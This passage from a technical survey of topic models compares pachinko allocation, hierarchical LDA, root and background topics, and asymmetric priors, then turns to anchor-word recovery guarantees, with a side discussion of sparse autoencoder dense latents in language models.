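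The results on practical tasks were mixed. Li and McCallum trained a separate model on each of five computing groups from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and assigned each of 1,209 test posts to the group whose model made it most probable. PAM was more accurate than LDA in every group. Overall accuracy was 84.7% for LDA and 87.3% for PAM, although the figures for the individual groups imply about 88.2% for PAM. In a later search test on 242,918 Associated Press news articles, PAM's average precision was 26.0% and LDA's was 26.3%, which was not a significant difference.

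### Hierarchical PAM

A super-topic without its own distribution over words cannot represent the vocabulary that several narrower topics share. Hierarchical PAM therefore gives every node such a distribution, including the root and the super-topics. Mimno and colleagues tried two versions. In the fixed-level version, each path through the graph has set probabilities, shared by all documents, of drawing the word from the root, the super-topic or the sub-topic. In the exit version, the root and each super-topic have an extra option to stop there and produce a word, so a super-topic with 20 sub-topics has 21 options.

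The second version resembles the nHDP in that words can come from topics above the lowest level, but it also lets super-topics share a sub-topic. When Mimno and colleagues fitted the fixed-level version to 20 Newsgroups, super-topics about Christianity, cryptography and Middle Eastern politics all used a sub-topic containing "agree", "reason", "matter" and "statement". In a tree, these words would have to go in a common ancestor or be repeated in three sub-topics. Neither would describe them well, because they belong to argument in general but not to posts about, say, graphics files.

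Mimno and colleagues compared the two versions on 5,000 abstracts from 11 medical journals in fields such as neurology, haematology and virology. They measured the probability of held-out abstracts and the mutual information between super-topics and journals, which is how much a word's super-topic helps to predict its journal. Zero means no help. The selection below leaves out the settings with 10 sub-topics, for which the published tables print identical results for both versions, probably by mistake.

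| Model | Super-topics, sub-topics | Log probability of held-out abstracts | Mutual information with journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | inferred | −441,167 | 0.26 |
| Fixed-level version | 10, 20 | −442,650 | 1.23 |
| Fixed-level version | 20, 100 | −438,132 | 1.37 |
| Exit version | 10, 20 | −435,736 | 0.66 |
| Exit version | 20, 40 | −438,082 | 0.19 |

Hierarchical PAM predicted better than hLDA at most settings. This is consistent with the argument against confining each document to a single path, though Blei and colleagues found that a model with this restriction can beat flat LDA. The exit version of hierarchical PAM predicted best, but with 20 super-topics and 40 sub-topics its upper level matched the journals less well than hLDA's did. Choosing between the versions by prediction alone would often mean choosing the one whose super-topics correspond less closely to medical fields.

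Matching the journals doesn't require a hierarchy either. Flat LDA at its best did about as well as hierarchical PAM with few super-topics, while the original PAM's super-topics had almost no relation to the journals. This is surprising because PAM models which topics occur together, and abstracts from one journal ought to combine similar topics.

Mimno and colleagues see it as an advantage that hierarchical PAM does not commit to a single hierarchy, because finding exactly the right tree then matters less. But the model does not infer the number of levels or nodes from the corpus. *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach* (2021) points out that it always has three levels of topics and that the user must choose how many topics each level contains. If the user chooses too many, most words go to the super-topics, only a few sub-topics get many words,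 and the model effectively becomes flat LDA. Mimno and colleagues count this as robustness because the model still works as a topic model, but its diagram would continue to show two layers of topics below the root.

### Inferring the number of nodes

*Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* (Li, Blei and McCallum, 2012) lets the data influence the number of topics in each layer. It extends the Chinese restaurant process, with words as the customers. Each word joins an existing super-topic or starts a new one, then chooses a sub-topic under it in a similar way. A new super-topic can reuse existing sub-topics, so a sub-topic can still have several parents.

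The method also leaves many links between super-topics and sub-topics unused. On the NIPS abstracts it produced 43 super-topics and 143 sub-topics, and the average super-topic used only 19 sub-topics. In the original PAM every link keeps some probability, so a reader has to decide how weak a link must be before ignoring it. In this method, a link is missing if no word in the corpus is assigned to it.

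Li and colleagues first tested the method on artificial documents with a known structure. They arranged a small vocabulary in a grid, made each sub-topic a row or column of words, and combined the sub-topics at random into super-topics. Each corpus had 100 documents of 200 words. Accuracy is the share of words that the fitted model assigned to the correct topic:

| Grid | True super-topics, sub-topics | Super-topic accuracy | Sub-topic accuracy |
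|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2, 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 5 × 5 | 3, 7 | 82.0% | 97.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 3, 7 | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| 10 × 10 | 4, 10 | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The most common error was splitting a super-topic, and in the corpus with the lowest accuracy one super-topic became three. These are good results for an upper layer that produces no words. But the test was favourable, because PAM generated the documents and the fitted model had the correct number of levels. The test shows that the method can often find the groups in a four-level graph, but not that it could distinguish such a graph from a deeper one or from flat topics with correlations.

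Li and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PAM on real text, using models of several sizes. They scored the models by the log probability of held-out documents from the five computing newsgroups and from 5,000 Rexa abstracts.

| Model | Newsgroups | Rexa |
|---|---|---|
| PAM, 20 super-topics, 100 sub-topics | −792,130 | −580,373 |
| PAM, 50 super-topics, 100 sub-topics | −789,740 | −577,450 |
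| PAM, 20 super-topics, 200 sub-topics | −785,470 | −574,964 |
| PAM, 50 super-topics, 200 sub-topics | −784,540 | −577,086 |
| hLDA | −790,312 | −581,317 |
| Nonparametric PAM | −783,298 | −575,466 |

Nonparametric PAM did about as well as the best manual setting on both corpora and significantly better than hLDA. The comparison may understate hLDA's performance, because Li and colleagues set its topic-word Dirichlet parameter to 0.01, and Mimno and colleagues found that hLDA produces hundreds of sub-topics at that value.

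The inferred graphs averaged 67 super-topics and 173 sub-topics for the newsgroups, and 33 and 181 for Rexa. The number of sub-topics seems to matter more for prediction than the number of super-topics. In ordinary PAM, doubling the sub-topics from 100 to 200 improved the newsgroup score by more than 5,000, but going from 20 to 50 super-topics with 200 sub-topics made no significant difference. We therefore shouldn't treat 67 as the number of topic combinations in the newsgroups, especially as the method tended to split super-topics in tests where the correct structure was known.

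Researchers still have to choose the number of levels by hand. Srivastava and Sutton (2018), in *Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines*, suggest that researchers had tried few graphs because each one was slow to fit. They trained a neural network to estimate each document's probabilities directly, which cut the time for a four-level model of 20 Newsgroups from 594 minutes to 11. This made a fifth level practical, so they compared four-level and five-level models using topic coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's top words are associated in text.

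| Corpus and size of the four-level model | Four levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 2 super-topics, 50 sub-topics | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50 super-topics, 100 sub-topics | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| NIPS, 2 super-topics, 50 sub-topics | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| NIPS, 50 super-topics, 100 sub-topics | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The fifth level brought no consistent gain, and Srivastava and Sutton note that coherence was sensitive to the starting values, especially on NIPS. Coherence also depends only on the sub-topics' word lists, so two graphs that grouped the same sub-topics differently would get the same score. Even a clear difference in coherence would therefore not have shown which number of levels was right.

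## Shared vocabulary and the root topic

Words such as "the" and "of" appear in almost every English document, and a topic model that keeps them must assign them to one or more topics. The original pachinko allocation puts widely shared words in ordinary sub-topics at the bottom of its graph, but hLDA puts them at the top. Blei and colleagues found the root topics of their computer science and psychology trees full of function words. These roots fit our expectation that a hierarchy has general topics above specialized ones, but whether they count as a success depends on why the words ended up there.

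### Why general words move to the top

The root is on every path, so its topic is the only one that every document can use. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of every abstract. The model could fit that frequency by putting the word in the root or in every second-level topic. But the root usually supplies a large share of each document's words. If it contained "database" and "query", abstracts on other branches would have to draw many of their words from a topic that fits them poorly. The posterior therefore favours a root made of words that are common across all branches. Only documents in a given branch use its second-level topic, so that topic fills with the words those documents share.

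The same reasoning explains why a node does not summarize its children. Suppose the sport topic gave "puck" a probability of 5%, as a summary of hockey and baseball might. A baseball article taking 30% of its words from sport would then use "puck" for 1.5% of its words, and a 200-word article would have only about a 5% chance of never mentioning it. In fact, almost no baseball articles use the word, so the model fits much better with "puck" in the hockey topic alone. A node's top words therefore tend to differ from those of its children, as Blei and colleagues point out for their trees. The upper node holds only the words that its documents have in common, so a reader has to look further down to find out what a branch is about.

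The settings reinforce this tendency. For the three-level trees, Blei and colleagues fixed m at 0.5 and π at 100. (Their text gives both values to m, but m must lie between zero and one.) The root's weight then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so under this prior nearly every document draws 40% to 60% of its words from the root. The prior carries as much weight as 100 observed words, and the average abstract in the computer science corpus has only about 127. Blei and colleagues also set the topics' Dirichlet parameter to 2.0 at the root, 1.0 in the middle and 0.5 at the bottom, which encourages a wider vocabulary in topics nearer the root.

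Function words are the obvious candidates to fill the half of each document reserved for one broad topic. *Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017) used a standard list of 524 stop words, the common words that analysts often delete before fitting a model. By the paper's word counts, stop words made up 37% of a *New York Times* sample and 46% of the State of the Union addresses.

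### General concepts and evenly spread words

A word needs to be spread evenly across documents to reach a root like this. A word that is very common in one branch and rare elsewhere belongs in that branch, however often it occurs overall. In the maximum-flow abstract that Blei and colleagues print, "method", "analysis" and "introduced" are at the root along with "the". These words are typical of scientific abstracts in general and have little to do with computing.

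The root topic isn't a general concept in the sense that sport is more general than hockey. A match report is about sport but may never use the word "sport", and a model fitted only to word counts has no other way to connect the report to that word. The root also depends on the collection. If we fit hLDA to a whole newspaper, "game" should end up in the sports branch, but if we fit it to the sports pages alone, "game" may join "the" at the root, even though its meaning hasn't changed.

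### Flat models that separate shared words

Blei and colleagues compared their tree-structured model, hLDA, with a flat 50-topic LDA model, in which function words ranked high throughout. Of the ten flat topics they print, five had only function words among their five most probable words, and two of those had identical lists. They conclude that hLDA's topics are easier to interpret. But a flat model can deal with shared words in several ways, which help show how much the tree contributes.

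The usual remedy is to delete stop words before fitting. Blei and colleagues call this reasonable but ad hoc, since it wouldn't work for collections of images, for example. Schofield and colleagues tested whether deletion improves the model or only its word lists. They compared removing stop words before fitting, removing them from the finished topics, and leaving them in. With 50 topics on the *Times* sample, average coherence was 0.060 with stop words left in, 0.127 with removal beforehand and 0.121 with removal afterwards. The timing of removal didn't significantly affect prediction of held-out text. The other words evidently formed much the same topics with or without the function words, although Schofield and colleagues noticed that some common content words dropped out. Part of LDA's poor performance against hLDA may therefore come from printing only five words per topic.

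Deleting stop words from an hLDA corpus would probably move the next most widespread words into the root topic, because with the settings above the prior would still give the root about half of each document.

Another remedy is to give the flat model a background distribution, which is in effect a root without a tree. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, let each word come from one of three places: the topics, a distribution of special words for that document, or a background shared by the whole collection. The probability of a word w is

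P(w) = λ₀ Σₜ P(w | t) θₜ + λ₁ S(w) + λ₂ B(w),

where θₜ is the document's weight for topic t, S is its special-word distribution, B is the background, and the λs are proportions that vary between documents. Without S, this is the usual factorization with one more column in the topic-word matrix. They fitted the model with 200 topics to four collections:

| Collection | Most probable background words | Share of words from the background |
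|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | set, number, results, case, problem | 10% |
| US patents | fig, end, extend, invent, view | 5% |
| Associated Press news | nation, sai, presid, polici, issu | 6% |
| Federal Register (US government notices) | tagnum, itag, requir, includ, section | 11% |

Some entries are word stems, such as "sai" for "say". The lists contain no function words, presumably because Chemudugunta and colleagues had already removed them, so the background consists of the next most evenly spread vocabulary. In the Federal Register, the top two entries appear to be formatting codes, which occur throughout the collection but are not general concepts.

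Adding the background did not significantly change how well the model retrieved relevant documents. The model's gains over LDA in this test came from the special words. We can't infer from this how much a background would help a flat model with function words left in, which is the comparison needed for hLDA.

Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, in *Rethinking LDA*, came closer to it by changing only the prior on the document weights. If a document has N words so far, and Nₜ of them belong to topic t, the probability that its next word comes from topic t is

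(Nₜ + αmₜ) / (N + α).

Here α controls the strength of the prior, and mₜ is topic t's expected share of the words in a document. LDA software normally uses a symmetric prior, in which every mₜ is equal. Wallach and colleagues estimated the shares from the corpus, so that one topic could be common in every document.

"Rethinking LDA: Why Priors Matter" compared symmetric and asymmetric priors on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, with stop words left in. In one model with a symmetric prior, every topic had the same prior weight, αmₜ = 0.080, and all five topics printed in the paper had "the" and "a" among their top words. In one model with an asymmetric prior, the most used topic had the top words "the a of to and is in" and a weight of 0.895, while a topic about carbon nanotubes and catalysts had a weight of 0.187. The asymmetric prior gave held-out words 3% to 5% more probability,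 depending on the number of topics.

An asymmetric prior on the words within topics brought no such benefit. Wallach and colleagues explain that such a prior biases every topic toward resembling the whole corpus, when topics ought to differ. When they allowed both priors to be asymmetric, the fitted prior on words became almost exactly symmetric.

The asymmetric prior also made repeated runs on the patents more similar. The average distance between two runs' topic assignments, where zero means identical, fell from 5.93 to 4.18. On newsgroup posts without stop words, it fell only from 3.49 to 3.36. The corpora differ in other ways, but this suggests that much of the disagreement between runs on the patents was in how they assigned function words to topics.

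A flat model can therefore gather function words in a few topics, so a root topic full of them is weak evidence that a corpus is hierarchical. Wallach and colleagues raise a similar doubt about pachinko allocation. Earlier studies had found it robust to very common words, but had not established whether this was due to its graph or its fitted Dirichlet parameters.

### The decoder bias

The offset b, or decoder bias, is the part of a sparse autoencoder most like a root topic. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) presents the autoencoder's output as a constant vector plus a sparse sum of directions. Every input gets the constant, just as every hLDA document can use the root. Girrbach and Akata's topic-model version of the autoencoder also has a background term.

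We can work out what the bias contains. In the version that *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes for robot-control models, the encoder has an adjustable offset of its own. This offset can cancel any effect of b on the activations, so we can hold the activations fixed while choosing b. The squared error is then smallest when

b = average of (x − D f(x)),

which is the average vector minus the average contribution of the latents. Suppose every text in a collection is about fruit, and the fruit direction is equally strong in all of them. The autoencoder can put that direction in b and needs no fruit latent. The sparsity penalty favours this, because it applies to activations and not to the bias.

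The analogy with a root topic is limited because documents can vary in how much they use the root, while every input gets the same amount of b. We also can't tell from the bias which constant features it combines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Looking at the inputs that activate b doesn't help us interpret it either, since it is the same for all of them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* also describes subtracting the average vector from the data before training, which removes shared content much as a stop-word list does.

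### Latents that fire on many inputs

A feature that is usually present but varies in strength needs a latent, and that latent will fire often. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports several such latents in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and responded more strongly later in the text. The next fired on about 35% and responded more strongly earlier in the text, excluding the first position. Both recurred in autoencoders trained in different ways. Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the less active latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. The paper attributes this to a failure of training.

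Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They used the language model Gemma 2 2B and counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed all the directions the dense latents spanned from the model's vectors, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the language model's vectors. A simple explanation for the pairs is that activations cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

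Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents by what they appeared to encode:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current subject, which changes from text to text | Steering the model along these directions changes what it writes about |
| Nullspace | For some, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing one pair lowers the uncertainty |
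| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing fairly well |
| Principal component | The direction in which the vectors vary most | One pair closely matches that direction |

Few of these resemble a general concept with narrower ones beneath it. Being late in a sentence, for example, does not. The closest match to hLDA's root is a pair of latents in an early layer. One fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

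The context-binding latents are even less like topics. A topic keeps the same word probabilities in every document, but one of these latents might track casinos in one text and healthcare in another. After steering the model, Sun and colleagues asked another language model which of two latents the generated text matched. It rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

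How often a latent fires is therefore a poor guide to its place in a hierarchy, and the training data also affect how finely an autoencoder divides its features. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), the most common tokens get a latent to themselves, while rarer ones share with tokens of similar meaning. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that latent frequencies in document-search models roughly follow the pattern of words in natural language, with a few very common latents and many rare ones. They treated the latents as words and applied a standard search formula, which weights each one by

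log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)],

where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the latent. Among 10,000 documents, a latent found in 100 gets a weight of about 4.6, and one found in 5,000 gets zero. This works like a gradual stop-word list. On both models that normally represent a document as a single vector, the method beat the model's own search scores, though this doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

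Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. As a group, the dense latents may cover the right directions without each latent matching a single true direction. They fire together so often that mixtures of the true directions could reconstruct the vectors equally well. Two such directions would be easier to separate with inputs that contain one and not the other.

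## Anchor words and provable recovery of flat topics

In a topic model, an anchor word belongs to only one topic, so that topic must be present wherever the word occurs. This helps to separate topics that usually appear together. If every topic has at least one anchor word, the topic-word matrix is separable. If the document weights also meet one further condition, an algorithm can provably recover the topics of a flat model from enough text.

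Donoho and Stodden introduced separability in the early 2000s to study when a nonnegative matrix factorization has only one solution. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm*, trace the idea back to earlier work on images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. One pixel may cover grass, soil and water, and analysts assumed that each material filled at least one pixel almost by itself. The equivalent for text would be that every topic has a pure document, one almost entirely about that topic. Ke and colleagues consider anchor words more plausible than pure documents, especially when documents are long.

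Before anchor words, the guarantees for topic models were weak. Finding the most likely topics is NP-hard even when there are only two, so no known method is fast in every case. Gibbs sampling and variational inference often work well, but when they return poor topics, the cause could be the approximation or the model. Methods with proofs either assumed that each document had a single topic or recovered only the space of all combinations of the topics, not the individual topics. *Learning Topic Models - Going beyond SVD* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) used anchor words to remove both limitations.

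### The algorithm on a three-word vocabulary

Most documents are too short to reveal their own expected word frequencies. Pairs of words are more useful, because we can average them over the whole corpus. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, describe the method in terms of probabilities:

1. Build the co-occurrence matrix. Its entry for words i and j is the probability that two words picked at random from the same document are i and then j.
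2. Divide each row by its sum. Row i now holds the probability of every second word, given that the first word is i.
3. Find one extreme row per topic, so that all other rows are mixtures of these. The words with the extreme rows are the anchors.
4. Write every other row as a mixture of the anchor rows. The proportions for word i are the probabilities of each topic, given that word.
5. Use Bayes' rule to turn these into the probability of each word, given the topic.

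Suppose the vocabulary is "match", "goalkeeper" and "ball", in that order. The tennis topic is (0.6, 0, 0.4) and the football topic is (0, 0.6, 0.4). (Real football reports use "match" all the time, but the example needs a word that belongs to tennis alone.) The topics are equally frequent, and every combination of document weights is equally likely. If one word in a document comes from tennis, another word in it then comes from tennis with probability 2/3 and from football with probability 1/3. Since "match" can come only from tennis, its row is

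2/3 × (0.6, 0, 0.4) + 1/3 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

The same calculation for the other words gives the full table:

| First word | Overall frequency | Second word "match" | Second word "goalkeeper" | Second word "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| goalkeeper | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ball | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The row for "ball" is the average of the other two, because "ball" is equally likely to come from either topic. If we plot the rows as points, "ball" falls halfway along the line between the two anchors. With three topics, the anchors would be the corners of a triangle, and so on.

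The anchor rows still mix words from different topics. "Goalkeeper" makes up 20% of the row for "match" because documents mix tennis with football. We now know that tennis accounts for all of the frequency of "match", which is 0.3, and half the frequency of "ball", which adds 0.2. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities of the two words in the original tennis topic.

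### What the theorem assumes

This worked because the documents differed in their mixtures. If every document were half tennis and half football, we would learn nothing about the rest of a document from seeing "match" in it. All three rows would be (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the line would shrink to a point.

The theorem rules this out with a condition on the second-moment matrix R, which has one row and one column per topic. The entry for topics j and k is the average, over documents, of the weight of j times the weight of k. R must have full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A background topic that took exactly a tenth of every document would break this condition. Its anchor words would be equally common in every kind of document, so their co-occurrence rows would equal the overall word frequencies, which are a mixture of the other topics' rows. This case matters for root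 topics too.

For n documents of N words each, with V words in the vocabulary and K topics, the assumptions are:

- The documents really do come from a topic model with K topics, K is known, and N is at least two. Each document's weights are an independent draw from the same distribution.
- Every topic has an anchor word whose probability in that topic is at least p.
- The largest average topic weight is at most a times the smallest.
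- R has full rank by a margin γ. To find the margin, scale each row of R to sum to one and take the smallest value of ‖xR‖₁ over all vectors x with ‖x‖₁ = 1. It is 1 if every document is pure, 1/3 in the tennis example, and 0 if all documents have the same mixture.

Arora, Ge and Moitra prove that the algorithm then recovers the topic-word matrix with an additive error of at most ε, apart from the numbering of the topics, if n is at least the larger of

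C₁ a⁴ K⁶ log V / (ε² p⁶ γ² N) and C₂ a² K⁴ log K / γ²,

where C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. The running time is polynomial, so it grows manageably with the size of the problem. The number of documents grows less manageably. If the first term is the larger, halving the error takes four times as many documents, and halving the anchor probability takes 64 times as many. With 100 topics and anchors of probability 0.01, the factor K⁶/p⁶ alone is 10²⁴. The theorem establishes that recovery is possible, but it is no guide to how much text is enough.

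Ding and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do without a condition on R. Finding the anchor words requires only that no topic's row in a rescaled R be a mixture of the other rows. Recovering the topics requires the rows to be affinely independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add to one. (Because document weights sum to one, this is equivalent to full rank.)

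Suppose every document is half sport and half business. The sport half is split between tennis and football, and the business half between banking and retail, in proportions that vary across documents. All four topics have the same average weight. Their anchor rows are the corners of a flat quadrilateral, and an algorithm can find all four. But a word whose row lies where the diagonals cross could belong equally to tennis and football or equally to banking and retail. Either choice fits every document exactly, even though every topic has an anchor.

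The guarantee also doesn't cover the document weights. Arora, Ge and Moitra point out that a short document contains too few words to determine its own weights, even if we know the topics perfectly. The algorithm can instead recover R, the average products of the weights. For pachinko allocation, this means we can learn the sub-topics and how strongly each pair occurs together, but not always the super-topics.

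### Speed and accuracy in practice

The first version of the algorithm was too slow to use because it solved a separate optimization problem for every word in the vocabulary to test whether that word was an anchor. It also recovered the topics by inverting a matrix, which often produced negative probabilities.

Arora and colleagues replaced the tests with a greedy search. It starts with the row farthest from the origin, then repeatedly adds the row farthest from the space spanned by those already chosen. A second pass rechecks each choice against the others. To recover the topics, they fit each row as a mixture of the chosen rows, with nonnegative proportions that sum to one, so the probabilities can't be negative. They prove that these changes preserve the guarantee.

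In tests on one machine, the version that minimizes squared error took 33 to 50 seconds, depending on the size of the corpus. After the program has counted the word pairs, most of the remaining work does not depend on the number of documents. Gibbs sampling, which passes through the whole corpus repeatedly, was at least ten times slower.

To measure accuracy on text with known topics, Arora and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 295,000 *New York Times* articles by Gibbs sampling, then used those topics to generate between 50,000 and 2 million artificial articles of 300 words each. Gibbs sampling recovered the topics more accurately from the smaller corpora, and the anchor-word methods did better on the larger ones. On artificial abstracts based on 1,100 from the NIPS conference, the anchor-word methods, which are faster, needed about 40,000 documents to match or beat Gibbs sampling.

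They also made the topics correlated by dividing them into ten groups of topics that tended to occur together. Errors rose with the correlation but fell as the corpus grew, and with unlimited data the correlation made no difference. This agrees with the theorem, in which a smaller γ increases the amount of text required but leaves the topics identifiable.

On the real articles, Gibbs sampling predicted held-out text slightly better than the anchor-word method. The anchor-word topics were more coherent and tended to contain more specific words, but they shared more top words with each other. The most similar pair of topics, one from each method, was about baseball. The Gibbs sampling topic had "ball" and "pitch" where the anchor-word topic had "season" and "Anaheim Angels".

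### How fast the error can fall

Later work asked how accurate any method could be. A minimax rate is the error that the best possible method can guarantee in the worst case, and a method that achieves it is optimal. For a fixed number of topics and long documents, Ke and colleagues give the rate for the topic-word matrix as roughly

√(V / (nN)),

where nN is the total number of words in the corpus. The error therefore falls whether we add documents or lengthen them. The rate for document weights is √(K / N), which does not improve with more documents. This is awkward for a shared-vocabulary tree, since its arrangement appears only in the document weights.

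Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2019) report in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* that the bounds proved for earlier anchor-word algorithms exceed the optimal rate by a factor of at least V^(3/2), where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, that factor is about 350,000. Their own method also estimates the number of topics, which the earlier algorithms require as input. In simulations, their method was faster and more accurate than the algorithm of Arora and colleagues, even though they gave that algorithm the correct number of topics.

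This requires a third assumption, beyond anchor words and document weights of full rank. Bing and colleagues state it as a limit on the angle between two topics' weights across the corpus. It means that a word from tennis must be a better sign than a word from football that other words in the same document come from tennis, and likewise for every pair of topics.

The optimal rates also depend on very long documents. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (Tran, Liu and Donnat, 2023) examines the conditions behind an optimal method by Ke and Wang, using a collection of 2,134 news articles with a vocabulary of 7,000 words. To qualify for the optimal rate, each article would need more than about 134,000 words, or at least 7,000 words in a collection of more than 300 billion articles. The actual articles have 300 to 700 words. Without these conditions, the proven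 bound for 500-word articles is over 4,000 times larger, which is too loose to be useful. Tran and colleagues say that Bing and colleagues' claim of optimality also requires documents with more words than the vocabulary. Ke and colleagues describe the optimal rate for short documents as unknown.

Much of the trouble comes from rare words, whose measured frequencies are mostly noise. Ke and Wang's theory requires even the rarest word to be about as frequent as the average one, which is not true of any natural language. Tran and colleagues drop infrequent words and assume that word probabilities within a topic fall quickly from the most common word to the rarest. Their error bound then grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size. This assumption is reasonable for most text, but it restricts the topics that we are trying to discover.

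### Recovery without anchor words

Anchor words are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. In 2015, Ge and Zou proposed a weaker condition called subset separability. Roughly, it allows a topic to be identified by several groups of words it shares with other topics, instead of by one word exclusive to it. If some words occur only in tennis and football, and others only in tennis and badminton, then tennis is the one topic common to both groups. The search is harder under this condition because the algorithm has to find edges or faces of the shape formed by the rows and work out where they meet. Tran and colleagues note that many anchor-word methods have no obvious extension to weaker conditions.

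Another approach puts the condition on the documents. Chen and colleagues treat topics as the corners of a shape enclosing the documents and choose the shape with the smallest volume. This shape is unique, and its corners are the true topics, if no topic is a linear combination of the others and the documents' topic weights are sufficiently scattered.

With three topics, we can draw the possible document weights as a triangle whose corners are pure documents. The weights are sufficiently scattered if the region they span contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, with a further condition that prevents the triangle from being rotated. No document has to be pure. Suppose each document has two topics in a 70:30 ratio, and all six such combinations occur. The region they span contains the circle, so the topics are identifiable. For mixtures of this kind, the region contains the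 circle only if the larger share is at least two thirds. At 60:40, an upside-down triangle with only 64% of the area also encloses every document, and if its corners are valid word distributions, the minimum-volume method will return the wrong topics.

Relaxing the anchor condition has a cost in accuracy. For N-word documents, Chen and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like

√(log(max(n, N)) / N),

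whereas separability allows a rate of 1/√(nN). With 10,000 documents of 300 words, and ignoring constants, these come to about 0.18 and 0.0006. Anchor words reduce the problem to picking rows from a list. Without them, the method has to locate the boundary of a cloud of documents, and each document's position is blurred by its small number of words. More documents do little to sharpen that boundary. Checking whether a set of weights is sufficiently scattered is also NP-complete in general, though Chen and colleagues suggest a random test that is usually right.

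Anchor words and minimum volume can also give different answers on the same data. In the earlier hockey example, the weight of narrow hockey is spread evenly between zero and one half. The anchor-word algorithm returns narrow hockey, because "game" and "puck" have the extreme rows. Minimum volume returns broad hockey, because the segment from sport to broad hockey is half as long and still contains every document. LDA favoured broad hockey for the same reason. Chen and colleagues show that maximizing LDA's likelihood implicitly minimizes the volume when all its document-level Dirichlet parameters equal one.

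### Evidence for anchor words in real text

A 2015 proof cited by Ding and colleagues gives a reason to expect something close to anchor words in large models. It shows that when topics are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution and the vocabulary grows fast enough relative to the number of topics, the probability that the topic-word matrix is approximately separable approaches one. Ding and colleagues add that topics fitted to real text by Gibbs sampling or variational inference are also approximately separable.

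We learn little about language from either point. The proof concerns topics drawn from a prior. Topic-model software often uses the same prior, which may push the fitted topics toward separability. Independent draws also describe related subjects poorly. Hockey and baseball share words because both are sports, and nested topics may share even more.

Arora and colleagues tested this more directly in simulations, using topics fitted to real text, which were not guaranteed to have anchor words. Even with unlimited artificial data from these topics, the original recovery method left some error. When the researchers gave each topic an artificial anchor word as probable as its top word, the error went to zero. So the fitted topics came close to having anchor words but did not quite have them.

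How closely the anchor-word assumption holds probably depends on the collection. Tran and colleagues expect it to be reasonable for research papers, which are full of specialized terms, but not for high school English essays, where the vocabulary is generic and the topics overlap.

Even if true anchors exist, the algorithm may choose other words. Suppose a misspelled name occurs in just one article. Its row then contains only that article's word frequencies, which a mixture of broad topics is unlikely to match, so the row looks like a corner. *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (Dasgupta, Poulis and Tosh, 2019) calls such words spurious anchors and attributes them to undersampling.

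The usual defence is to delete rare words first. *A New Anchor Word Selection Method for the Separable Topic Discovery* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2019) removed words that appeared in fewer than 150 documents of 20 Newsgroups. Together with removing very common words, this cut the vocabulary from 61,188 words to 1,935. But the words most likely to belong to a single topic are specialized, and many specialized words are rare, so this filtering may also remove true anchors.

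He and colleagues then compared the greedy search for extreme rows with a method that looks for words that seldom occur together. Both methods used the same procedure to recover 100 topics from the anchors. The scores below are the average coherence of each topic's ten most probable words, and values closer to zero are better.

| Corpus | LDA | Extreme rows | Words that seldom co-occur |
|---|---|---|---|
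| NIPS papers | −866.6 | −599.9 | −188.9 |
| Political blog posts | −949.1 | −864.2 | −450.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | −894.8 | −900.0 | −874.9 |
| Enron emails | −1096.4 | −1137.3 | −1137.5 |

On the two smaller corpora, at the top of the table, the choice of anchors made a large difference. Two sensible methods would probably agree more closely if the anchors were obvious in the data. The higher scores don't show that the new anchors are the true ones. Coherence doesn't penalize repetition, so a hundred similar topics made of common words could also score well.

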